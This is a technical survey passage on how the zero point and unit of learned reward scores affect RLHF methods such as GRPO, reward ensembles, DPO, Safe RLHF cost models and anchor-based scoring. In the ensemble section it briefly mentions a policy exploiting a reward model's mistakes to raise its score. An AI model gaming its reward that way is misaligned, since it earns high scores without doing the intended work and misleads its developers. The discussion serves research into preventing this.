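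Units matter again when developers add several rewards together. Suppose response A passes a 0/1 check and C fails it, while the reward model scores A at 0 and C at 3. The totals are 1 and 3, so C wins. Dividing the reward model's scores by ten changes the totals to 1 and 0.3, so A wins. Standardising the totals afterwards can't change which response wins. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) therefore puts the rewards on a common scale before adding them. It takes the scaling from responses that the model being trained wrote before reinforcement learning and keeps it fixed, because the spread of rewards fluctuates a lot early in training.

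### What GRPO does to the scale

GRPO standardises the scores within each prompt's group of responses, which removes both the offset and the unit. Scores of 100, 101 and 103, or of 0, 10 and 30, therefore give the same advantages as scores of 0, 1 and 3. The relative spacing of the scores still affects the advantages in groups of three or more, but Vojnovic and Yun show that two responses always get advantages of +1 and −1, so only their order matters.

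They show that, with very large groups, GRPO maximises expected reward divided by the standard deviation of the policy's rewards on each prompt, while $\beta$ stays fixed. In terms of the original scores, the penalty's weight is $\beta$ times that standard deviation. A prompt whose responses all score within a tenth of a point of each other therefore gets a much weaker penalty than one whose responses are several points apart. GRPO thus replaces the unit that came from the judges' noise with the spread of the policy's scores, which changes as the policy changes.

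If there are only two possible answers and the policy gives the better one with probability $p$, that answer's advantage in a large group is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, whether it scores 0.01 points higher than the other or 10. The effect is less regular in groups of intermediate size. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studied a reward with a bonus for diverse answers and found that dividing by the standard deviation moved the point where training settles by up to 0.19. Policies with 9 billion parameters, trained with groups of four and eight, ended up within 0.01 of the predicted values.

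Rescaling does the most harm when the scores are nearly equal. Three responses with scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.03 get the same advantages as responses with scores of 0, 1 and 3, although judges would prefer the best of them to the worst only 50.7% of the time. Differences that small may be only error in the reward model. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models this error as independent noise on each score and examines how often an advantage has the wrong sign. In a group of eight, a response whose true score is one standard deviation of the noise above the group mean gets a negative advantage 14% of the time, or 46% if its lead is a tenth as large. Dividing by a small standard deviation then enlarges all the advantages, including those with the wrong sign.

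*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores with and without the division. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 57% to 61% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, and from 61% to 68% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. The change made little difference in mathematics, where the reward was an error-free 0 or 1. When the method also rewarded diversity, removing the division raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 3 points but lowered the creative-writing score by about 1 point, well within the margin of error.

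Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Arena* that when all the rewards in a group are exactly tied, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. This happens often with 0/1 rewards, early in training because every answer is wrong and later because every answer is right. A reward model with continuous scores almost never produces an exact tie, so a group that should get no weight usually gets full weight.

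Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, found a similar problem with fractional rewards. They trained models to recommend films to Reddit users, and one candidate reward was the share of people in the thread who suggested the film. If only one of eight recommendations scores above zero, scaling by group gives it an advantage of 2.65, whether one person out of 40 suggested the film or all 40 did. One training run with this reward diverged, and its KL divergence from the base policy rose from 0.6 to 47. But another model trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of its lists, and scaling by group helped it, so they regard the example as a worst case.

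One alternative is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the relative sizes of gaps on different prompts. However, differences in offset between prompts can then affect the size of the advantages. Suppose a batch has scores of 0, 1 and 3 on one prompt and 100, 101 and 103 on another. The standard deviation of all six is about 50, compared with 1.25 within each prompt, so every advantage shrinks by a factor of about 40. Subtracting each prompt's mean before computing the standard deviation avoids this.

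### Thresholds and nonlinear functions

A developer filtering training data might keep every response that scores at least 1. If three tax answers score 0, 1 and 3, the filter keeps two of them. Three poems of matching quality would score 2, 3 and 5 if poems have an offset of 2, and the filter would keep them all. With an offset of −2, the poems would score −2, −1 and 1, and the filter would keep only the best. Reward models with either offset fit the comparisons equally well, but the filtered data would contain very different proportions of poetry and tax advice.

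A rule for refusing to answer has the same weakness. A system that refuses whenever its best candidate scores below 1.5 would answer the tax question but, with the offset of −2, would never write a poem. Constraints in training also depend on the offset. A policy that picks each of the three poems equally often has an average score of 1.33, which satisfies a requirement to average at least 1 on every prompt. With an offset of −2, the average is −0.67, and the policy can only meet the requirement by always giving the best poem. If the requirement applies to the average over all prompts, only the average offset matters, but that is arbitrary too. Keeping the best third of responses to each prompt would avoid the problem, but it would also keep a third of the responses to a prompt where all of them are bad.

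Applying a nonlinear function to the scores is risky even if no step compares scores across prompts. For example, a developer might cap scores at 2 to stop the policy from chasing extreme values. The three responses then score 0, 1 and 2, and with $\beta = 1$ and equal base probabilities, the best policy gives C 67% of the time. If an offset of 2 is added before capping, all three scores reach the cap and C's probability stays at a third. With an offset of −2, the cap has no effect and C's probability is 84%.

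*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) notes that every nonlinear transformation is sensitive to the offset. Its method subtracts the score of a chosen response to the same prompt before applying the transformation. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces each response's score with the share of the base policy's responses to that prompt that score lower. Both methods remove the effect of the offset, because it is the same for every response to a prompt.

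### The minimum or median of several reward models

A policy can raise its score by exploiting a reward model's mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this by training five reward models from different random seeds and combining their scores so that a response has to score well under more than one model. For example, they took the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. Taking the minimum worked less well.

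But the five models can have different offsets on the same prompt, and Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the minimum and the median meaningless. Suppose one model scores A, B and C at 0, 1 and 3, while a second scores them at 0, 1 and −2 because of a flaw in C. The minimum for each response is 0, 1 and −2, so B comes first. Adding 10 to all of the second model's scores doesn't change its preferences, but the first model's scores are now always the minimum, so the second model's low score for C has no effect and C comes first.

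Subtracting the standard deviation doesn't help, because a difference in offset looks like disagreement about every response. The plain mean avoids this problem, since the offsets add the same amount to every response's score, but it isn't cautious when the models disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues solved the problem by centring the scores during training. Their ensembles reduced the exploitation of errors but didn't eliminate it, because the models often made the same mistakes.

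Later researchers looked for less compute-intensive ways to combine models. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several, including ensembles that share most of their network and methods that average the weights of several reward models. Averaging weights leaves one network with one offset per prompt, so there are no separate scores whose offsets could differ.

### Episodes that the policy can end

So far, each response has had one score. When a reward model scores every step of an agent's work, training adds up the scores, so a constant added to each step's score counts once per step. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, model judges as comparing the total rewards of two episodes with the same number of steps. Adding $k$ to every step's reward changes both totals by the same amount, so these comparisons can't determine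 $k$.

If a robot earns 0.1 points per step for tidying a room, stopping after 2 steps earns 0.2 points and working for 10 steps earns 1.0, so the robot should keep working. Another reward model, which fits the same comparisons equally well, gives 0.5 points less for every step. Stopping after 2 steps now earns −0.8 and working for 10 earns −4.0, so a robot trained on these scores learns to quit early. In general, if a constant $k$ is added to every step's score, the longer episode leads by $0.8 + 8k$, and the choice flips at $k = -0.1$. A large positive $k$ rewards the robot for dragging the job out.

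GRPO doesn't fix this, because $k$ adds different amounts to episodes of different lengths in the same group. Having judges compare episodes of different lengths would fix it, because their log-odds would then include the $8k$. Theorists often avoid the problem by fixing the length. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024), for example, treats a finished response as remaining in its final state until a maximum length $H$. If the idle steps also receive $k$, every total rises by $kH$ and the differences between totals stay the same. Giving idle steps a reward of zero causes the problem, because it assumes that zero on the learned scale is worth as much as doing nothing.

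### Learning cautiously from a fixed dataset

Developers who can't collect new comparisons have to work with the ones they have, and these may say little about some of the responses a policy could give. Trusting the best-fitting reward model can then go badly wrong. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which the policy that is best under the fitted rewards falls short of the true optimum by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. The cautious approach is to consider every reward function that fits the data reasonably well and choose the policy whose worst case is best:

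$$\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of plausible reward functions. If it contains $r$, it also contains $r - c$ for every constant $c$, because subducting a constant doesn't change how well $r$ fits the comparisons. The worst case is therefore minus infinity for every policy, so maximising it can't favour one policy over another. Requiring all scores to be at least zero makes the worst case finite. However, the lowest allowed offset then puts the worst response at zero, so the rule measures how far each policy scores above the worst response.

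Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the comparison explicit. They subtract the expected reward of a fixed comparison policy $\mu$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big).$$

The same offset appears in both rewards, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Comparisons therefore limit the uncertainty about the difference between two rewards but not about either one alone. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two options whose rewards are weighted sums of two features. Both options have the first feature and only one has the second, so comparing them gives no information about the first feature's weight. The uncertainty about either option's reward can then be arbitrarily large, but the uncertainty about the difference is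 at most 1.

The policy we subtract can change which response has the best worst case. Suppose we know from the data that B is 1 point better than A, but C could be anywhere from 1 point worse than A to 7 points better. The table gives each response's worst case when $\mu$ always gives A, always gives B or always gives C.

| Response | Worst case against A | Worst case against B | Worst case against C |
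|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | −7 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −6 |
| C | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The cautious choice is B when responses are compared against A or B, but C when they are compared against C. We know least about C, but it is the only response certain to be no worse than C. So a badly chosen comparison policy can lead a cautious method to favor the responses we know least about.

The same reasoning gives the method's main guarantee, that the chosen policy is at least as good as $\mu$ if the true reward is in $\mathcal{R}$. This holds because $\mu$ always has a worst case of zero against itself, so the chosen policy's worst case is at least zero. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend a $\mu$ that matches how one side of the recorded pairs was written, which ensures that training does no worse than the data. Zhu and colleagues give a similar rule of thumb, which is to subtract the features that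 are most common in the data.

A stronger guarantee requires the data to cover the better policies too, which is hard for long episodes. If a good policy is twice as likely as the policy that collected the data to take each of ten steps, it is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely to produce the whole episode. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering individual steps isn't enough in general. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a guarantee based on coverage of individual steps, but that guarantee also depends on constants that describe how well the choices identify the rewards.

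Finding the best worst case is computationally hard in general, so Mei and colleagues use a shortcut. They fit the reward model and add a penalty proportional to $J^*(r)$, the highest value of the training objective that any policy can reach under $r$. This discourages reward models that promise a lot. But $J^*(r)$ is the average of $\beta \ln Z(x)$, so subtracting 1,000 from every score lowers it by 1,000 at no cost in fit, and the scores would sink forever. Mei and colleagues stop this by requiring the average score under a comparison policy $\mu$ to be zero. Averaging the earlier formula for $r$ over $\mu$ then gives

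$$J^*(r) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \mu}\left[\ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

If $\mu$ is the base policy, this is a KL divergence between the base policy and $\pi^*$, and penalising it pulls the trained policy back towards the base policy. Mei and colleagues set $\mu$ to the base policy in simulations with ten options, and their method came consistently closer to the best policy than maximum likelihood alone. If $\mu$ is instead the distribution of preferred answers in the dataset, the penalty falls as those answers become more likely.

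These two choices can have opposite effects. With scores of 0, 1 and 3, $\beta = 1$ and equal base probabilities, $J^*$ is 0.74 if $\mu$ is the base policy and −0.93 if $\mu$ always gives C. Doubling the gaps between the scores raises $J^*$ to 2.26 in the first case and lowers it to −1.08 in the second. The same penalty therefore shrinks the gaps when $\mu$ is the base policy and widens them when $\mu$ always gives C.

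## A zero set by convention and a zero that is measured

Mei and colleagues remove the free constant by requiring the average score under a comparison policy to be zero. This zero is a convention, and it could be set the same way even if every response in the data were dreadful. A measured zero marks a point where something changes, such as where judges stop calling responses acceptable. Maps use both kinds. Zero longitude runs through Greenwich because a conference chose it in 1884, while zero latitude is the line halfway between the poles, which navigators had to find.

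A measured zero can be wrong. For example, if a score of zero should mean that judges are evenly split on whether a response is acceptable, but they reject four out of five responses with that score, the zero is in the wrong place. Judgements of responses can't show that a zero set by convention is wrong, although people can misread what it means.

### Centring the scores

The simplest convention subtracts the mean, so that the scores of the $n$ responses to a prompt sum to zero:

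$$r'(x, y_i) = r(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r(x, y_j).$$

If we subtract the mean, scores of 0, 1 and 3 for A, B and C become −1.33, −0.33 and 1.67. If we add a fourth response with an original score of 8, the mean rises to 3 and C's score drops from 1.67 to 0, although C itself hasn't changed.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) ranks software agents' attempts at a task. It groups the attempts by outcome, fits Bradley-Terry scores within each group and re-centres the scores after every fitting step. It can do this safely because the next stage uses only relative values. But a failed attempt that scores zero is very different work from a successful attempt with the same score.

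Two early projects at OpenAI shifted their reward models' scores so that human-written text averaged zero. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, used the human-written summaries in their dataset. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, used demonstrations written by labellers and noted that a shift does not change the reward model's loss.

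A positive score on such a scale does not show that a text is better than what a person would write, because subtracting one constant from every score can't remove an offset that differs between prompts. If the human tax answer scores 1 and the human poem scores 5, subtracting their average of 3 leaves −2 and 2. A tax answer as good as the human one then scores −2, while a poem somewhat worse than the human one can still score above zero. Subtracting the human text's score separately for each prompt would fix this, but the score would then be a comparison with an anchor.

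### Penalties during reward-model training

Developers can also centre the scores while the reward model trains, by adding a penalty to its loss. *BaseReward* (2025) describes a penalty on the square of $r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l)$, which is smallest when the two scores in a pair lie equally far above and below zero. The zero then depends on which responses the dataset pairs. If judges compared only A and B, the penalty pushes the scores of A, B and C towards −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. If they compared only B and C, it pushes them towards −2, −1 and 1. *BaseReward* reports trying weights of up to 0.1 and leaves the penalty out of its default set-up.

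Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, square the average score of a whole training batch instead. For a batch $\mathcal{B}$ of pairs, their batch-wise sum-to-zero penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BSR}} = \left(\frac{1}{2|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\big[r(x_i, y_{i,w}) + r(x_i, y_{i,l})\big]\right)^2.$$

A prompt with a high offset can cancel one with a low offset in the same batch, but the next batch will mix the prompts differently. If $m$ is the average score of a randomly drawn pair, the expected penalty is $(\mathbb{E}[m])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(m)/|\mathcal{B}|$. The penalty therefore pulls the overall average toward zero at full strength, but with a batch of 64 pairs it shrinks differences between prompts at only 1/64 of that strength.

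Hong and colleagues used the penalty to stop reward models from overfitting, not to find a meaningful zero. They trace the overfitting to a growing spread in the size of the internal vectors from which the last layer computes the score. With the penalty, their reward models with 8 billion parameters gained more than 5% on complex preference predictions. A policy trained with one of them wrote responses 40% shorter, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 7%. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) describes the penalty as suppressing extreme rewards globally. That may well be worth doing, but it doesn't give the zero a meaning. If the network adds a bias term to the final score, a model trained with a penalty that pulls the average towards 7 would fit the comparisons equally well.

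### The zero implied by direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on the relation between a reward and its best policy, which Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, write as $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the trained policy to the base policy, plus $\beta \ln Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels from the loss. What remains is an implied reward,

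$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The implied reward has a zero of its own for every prompt, because the policy's probabilities sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}\big] = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 1.$$

An implied reward of zero means the response is exactly as likely as under the base policy, and a positive reward means training made it more likely. Since the average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ is 1, at least one response to every prompt must have an implied reward of zero or more, even if all of them are bad.

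This zero also depends on $\beta$. It lies near the base policy's average score when $\beta$ is very large and near the score of the best response when $\beta$ is very small. The table compares the conventions, using equal base probabilities for DPO.

| Convention | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as first given | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Scores sum to zero | −1.33 | −0.33 | 1.67 |
| Pair penalty, only A and B compared | −0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
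| Pair penalty, only B and C compared | −2.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO with $\beta = 1$ | −2.07 | −1.07 | 0.93 |
| DPO with $\beta = 0.5$ | −2.46 | −1.46 | 0.54 |

Every row predicts the same choices, but B's score is positive in two rows and negative in the other four. A developer who kept only responses with positive scores would therefore keep or discard B depending on the convention used.

### Good and bad labels

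The most direct way to measure a zero is to show judges one response at a time and ask whether it is good. As Wang, Nagpal and colleagues point out, a reward model trained on such labels by logistic regression learns the log-odds that a judge will call the response good:

$$r(x,y) = \ln \frac{P(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{1 - P(\text{good} \mid x, y)}.$$

If the score $r$ is the log-odds that the judge labels a response "good", a score of 0 means even odds and a score of 1 means a 73% probability. These scores have no arbitrary offset, so nonlinear functions of them are safe to use. For example, $\ln \sigma(r)$ is the logarithm of the probability of a "good" label.

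Labels on single responses don't separate the best responses well. If judges call B good 99% of the time and C good 99.9% of the time, it takes thousands of labels to tell them apart, but direct comparisons might quickly show that most judges prefer C. This is a reason to collect both labels and comparisons.

### The Safe RLHF cost model

The phantom player, a device from statistics, suggests how to combine the two. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) describes two ways to keep scores from growing too large. The first adds a fraction of a win and a loss to every pair's record. This shrinks the gaps but leaves the offset free, so the analyst still has to centre the scores. The second has every item play imaginary games against a phantom player of strength zero. If each item wins half of these games, the scores settle where the items' average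 chance of beating the phantom is one half. With their gaps held fixed, A, B and C would score −1.27, −0.27 and 1.73. This zero is still a convention, because nobody observed the phantom's games. Using real judgements for the phantom's record would make the zero a measurement.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, do this for harm. Their crowdworkers labelled each response as safe or harmful, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They also compared responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model learned from the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model $C$ learned from the harmlessness comparisons and the labels together. Let $y_w$ be the more harmful response in a pair, and let $s$ be +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The cost model's loss on the pair is

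$$-\ln \sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \ln \sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w)\big) - \ln \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l)\big).$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two treat each label as the result of a comparison with a virtual response on the boundary between safe and harmful, which has a cost of zero. A harmful response beats the virtual one and a safe response loses to it. Calling the boundary zero is still a choice, but the labels determine which responses fall on each side. The loss uses the same sigmoid for labels and comparisons, which assumes that people are equally noisy at both tasks.

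Reinforcement learning then maximises helpfulness while requiring the policy's average cost, plus an adjustable margin, to be at most zero. Training raises the weight on cost when the policy exceeds this limit and lowers the weight when the policy is below it. Without a meaningful zero, developers would have to choose a fixed weight. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, and their method balanced helpfulness and safety better than any of them. Using a plain safety classifier's output as the cost reduced harm much less, which suggests that comparisons add useful information about how harmful a response is.

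Human labellers judged 53.08% of the starting model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the policy's responses after three rounds of training. The cost model's score fell on the correct side of zero for 95.62% of test responses in the first round and about 85% in the second and third, when researchers were also writing prompts designed to provoke harm.

A limit on the average cost also depends on the distances from zero. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, so they meet a limit of zero even though one is clearly harmful. The labels determine where zero is, but how many safe responses it takes to offset a harmful one depends on the scale's unit, which comes from the noise in the judges' comparisons.

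According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one later method replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability. The guarantee applies to the cost model's output, so it still depends on where that model's zero lies. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) keeps a limit of zero but treats the cost as learned from comparisons alone. Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's costs doesn't change how well they fit the comparisons, so the comparisons can't show whether a policy meets the limit.

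Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that comparisons can outweigh the labels. In their example, a very safe response has a cost of −0.9, and judges always rank a second safe response as more harmful. If there are twice as many comparisons as labels, as when five labeled responses are compared in all ten pairs, the best-fitting cost for the second response is about 0.1, so the model would class it as harmful.

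The example doesn't match Dai and colleagues' loss, which counts a response's label again for every pair it appears in. With this weighting, the second response's best cost satisfies $\sigma(C_2) = \sigma(-0.9 - C_2)$, so $C_2 = -0.45$, which is still on the safe side. Adding more comparisons with safe responses wouldn't change its sign, because at a cost of zero, each label lowers the cost with strength 0.5, and each comparison with a response of negative cost raises it with less than that. The comparisons still move safe responses towards the boundary, so the cost is no longer exactly the log-odds of the label.

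The cost model makes mistakes. Pandit and colleagues report that it assigned a cost of 0.80 to a reply telling someone to call a locksmith, and 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical. They attribute these errors to the model's sensitivity to alarming words. Their alternative, a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, agreed with human safety judgements about 92% of the time.

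### Whose threshold?

The two teams also define the boundary between safe and unsafe differently. Pandit and colleagues label a response unsafe if it contains anything that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's intentions. The same response could therefore score above zero in one system and below zero in the other without either being wrong.

Individual labellers also differ. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed about safety only 66.53% of the time. Suppose everyone places responses on the same quality scale, but half of the labellers tend to call a response good once it scores above 0 and the other half only above 4. If each labeller's answers follow a sigmoid around their own threshold, the pooled labels split evenly at a score of 2. If three quarters of the labellers are lenient, the even split moves to 0.64. Changing the mix of labellers this way doesn't change their comparisons,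 because each person's threshold cancels when they compare two responses.

A zero measured from labels therefore depends on who gave the labels and what instructions they followed. It can be useful, since a company may want to know what its trained reviewers would reject. But when the company changes its reviewers or guidelines, it has to measure the zero again. Recording who gave each label would let the company estimate a threshold for each reviewer, but the company would still have to decide whose threshold to use.

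### Two thresholds

One threshold is enough to fix the zero if the model already has a unit. Reward models that also learn how much judges disagree about each response lack a unit as well, so Fang and colleagues use two thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that a response with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$ passes each threshold, and let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ convert these into distances on the standard normal curve. Since $z_k = (r - \tau_k)/s$, we have two equations in two unknowns, and solving them gives

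$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

If the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response passes the lower one 84.1% of the time and the higher one 30.9% of the time, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -0.5$, so $s = 2/1.5 = 1.33$ and $r = -1 + 1.33 = 0.33$. A more divisive response might pass the lower threshold 69.1% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time. Its $z$ values are 0.5 and 0, so $s = 4$ and $r = 1$. The second response has the higher mean, but the model predicts that it wins only 56% of comparisons with the first because opinions about it vary so much.

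The thresholds fix the scale much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. The estimated mean and standard deviation are sensitive to errors in the pass rates when the two rates are close together. If we overestimate the divisive response's second pass rate as 55%, its estimated standard deviation rises from 4 to 5.3 and its estimated mean from 1 to 1.67.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which they knew each response's true mean and standard deviation. They drew the threshold labels from the true quality distribution, and the model recovered both quantities. When they corrupted 40% of the labels, it still did better than a model without threshold labels.

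The researchers had no threshold labels for real text, so they made them from the scores of Skywork, an existing reward model, and two DeepSeek language models. The DeepSeek models graded each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, and the researchers combined the grades into a weighted sum. For each model's scores, they subtracted the average over the training set and put the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. They then trained reward models on several preference datasets. The table gives some of their accuracies on RewardBench, a test of pairwise choices, for models with 3 or 8 billion parameters.

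| Training method | MultiPref data, 3B | HelpSteer3 data, 3B | HelpSteer2 data, 8B | Label source on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 71.7% | 79.4% | 87.1% | – |
| Mean and variance, no thresholds | 73.2% | 78.7% | 88.2% | – |
| Thresholds from Skywork | 82.1% | 82.7% | 88.0% | 93.1% |
| Thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.4% | 79.9% | 88.8% | 86.1% |
| Thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.8% | 87.6% | 81.7% |

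Threshold labels helped a lot on MultiPref and hardly at all on HelpSteer2. Some of the gain may come from copying a better judge, since Skywork alone scores 93.1% and the baselines had no access to its judgments. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on HelpSteer3 with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than Flash itself.

The zero in these experiments comes from the distribution of the source's scores, so a quarter of the responses fall below the lower threshold however good or bad the dataset is. If every response became worse by the same amount on the source's scale, the mean and percentiles would shift by that amount too, and the labels would not change. Labels from Skywork can also carry over its arbitrary differences in offset between prompts, because the researchers subtracted a single average for the whole dataset. The DeepSeek labels are better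 in this respect, since those models graded every response on the same scale from 1 to 10. A cut-off at a fixed grade, such as 6, would have kept more of the meaning of those grades than a percentile does.

The experiments on real text don't test the zero either. Fang and colleagues measured pairwise accuracy, then used the scores to pick the best of up to 64 responses and to train a policy with PPO, where their models held up better than the alternatives. But a prompt's offset cancels in all three uses. Testing the zero would require fresh good/bad labels on new prompts, to check whether judges are evenly split where the model predicts they will be.

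### Learned anchors and ordinal grades

A model can learn a dividing point without measuring anything new. Wang, Jia and colleagues add a "utility anchor" with its own score $a$ for each prompt, and train the model so that the preferred response beats the anchor and the anchor beats the other response:

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - a\big) - \ln \sigma\big(a - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

For one pair with fixed scores, this loss is smallest when $a$ is halfway between the two scores, which is the same point the pair penalty would set to zero. In the training data, each prompt has one winning response and three losing ones, so three responses count as worse than the anchor even if all four are excellent.

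Wang, Jia and colleagues contrast their method with KTO, which learns from labels on single responses. KTO sets its dividing point at $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the policy from the base policy. This is the policy's average implied reward, so the dividing point moves during training even if the labels and the labellers' standards stay the same.

A familiar grading scale doesn't set a zero by itself. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the model assigns a probability to each grade on a finite scale and predicts a choice from the chance that one response's grade exceeds the other's. If trained only on comparisons, it could grade two responses 3 and 4, or 8 and 9, and predict the same winner. Training also pushes winners towards the top of the scale and losers towards the bottom, so a high grade may mean only that the response tends to win.

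The researchers therefore added labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", each tied to a region of the scale. The labels changed the models' average accuracy across the benchmarks by at most 1 point, and sometimes lowered it. A model could learn exactly which responses are bad and still rank responses to the same prompt no better than before, so these results don't show that the labels failed.

### A zero found by adding values

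L. L. Thurstone and Lyle Jones proposed a measurement that doesn't ask anyone where to draw a line. In *The Rational Origin for Measuring Subjective Values* (1957), they had people compare bundles of goods as well as single items, and looked for the zero at which values add up. If the comparisons give two items scores of $s_A$ and $s_B$ and the bundle of both a score of $s_{AB}$, the constant $k$ that we must add to every score satisfies

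$$(s_A + k) + (s_B + k) = s_{AB} + k, \quad \text{so} \quad k = s_{AB} - s_A - s_B.$$

If a lamp scores 0, a pen scores 1 and the two together score 4, then $k = 3$. Adding 3 to each score makes the lamp worth 3, the pen 4 and the bundle 7, and zero is the value of getting nothing. Comparing the lamp directly with nothing would be less informative, because almost everyone would choose the lamp and the gap would have no finite estimate.

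The method assumes that one item's value doesn't depend on having the other, and that values add on the scale derived from noisy choices. Comparing several bundles tests these assumptions, since each gives its own estimate of $k$ and the estimates should agree.

Two answers to the same question would fail this test. If each scores 3 and the pair scores 3.1, because a second correct answer adds little, then $k = -2.9$ and each answer appears to be worth only 0.1. The method is better suited to work made of separate parts, such as robot episodes, where a longer episode contains more steps. Even there the steps' values have to add up, so the zero would be in the wrong place if the robot tidied the same shelf twice.

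## Scoring one response against an anchor

Thurstone and Jones needed bundles of goods to find their zero. A simpler method is to compare every response to a prompt with the same anchor and score an even match as zero. Zero then means "as good as the anchor", so a response that scores zero against a bad anchor is also bad.

### Three scores from one comparison

Write $p_a(y)$ for the probability that a judge prefers response $y$ to the anchor $a$. We can turn the comparison into a score in three ways. The first is the probability $p_a(y)$ itself. The second is its log-odds,

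$$\ell_a(y) = \ln \frac{p_a(y)}{1 - p_a(y)}.$$

The third is a win or loss, which is 1 if the judge picks $y$ and 0 if the judge picks the anchor. If we ask many judges, their average score approaches $p_a(y)$. But asking a language model again adds nothing if it always gives the same verdict on the same pair. With A as the anchor, such a judge gives B and C a score of 1 each, so the scores don't show the difference between them.

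Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, used an early version of the log-odds score. They trained a language model with 11 billion parameters to read two responses and output the label of the better one, and used the label's probability as the preference probability. To score a single response, they set the reward of a baseline response to zero and computed the log-odds that the response beats the baseline, which was a random sample from the base policy. Response C therefore scores 3 if that sample is A and 2 if it is B.

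In theory, this arbitrariness did no harm in their method. They drew responses from the base policy and accepted each one with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the remaining candidates. If a different baseline shifts every score by the same amount, $r_{\max}$ shifts with them and the acceptance probabilities stay the same. This relies on the Bradley-Terry model, under which changing the baseline does shift every score equally.

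### Changing the anchor under Bradley-Terry

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds, so that $p_a(y) = \sigma(r(y) - r(a))$. Taking log-odds undoes the sigmoid and leaves $\ell_a(y) = r(y) - r(a)$. For a second anchor $b$,

$$\ell_b(y) - \ell_a(y) = r(a) - r(b),$$

which doesn't depend on $y$. Changing the anchor therefore shifts all log-odds scores by one constant, and every difference between two responses stays as it was.

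The probability score behaves differently. Substituting the shifted log-odds into the sigmoid gives

$$p_b(y) = \sigma\big(\ell_a(y) + r(a) - r(b)\big).$$

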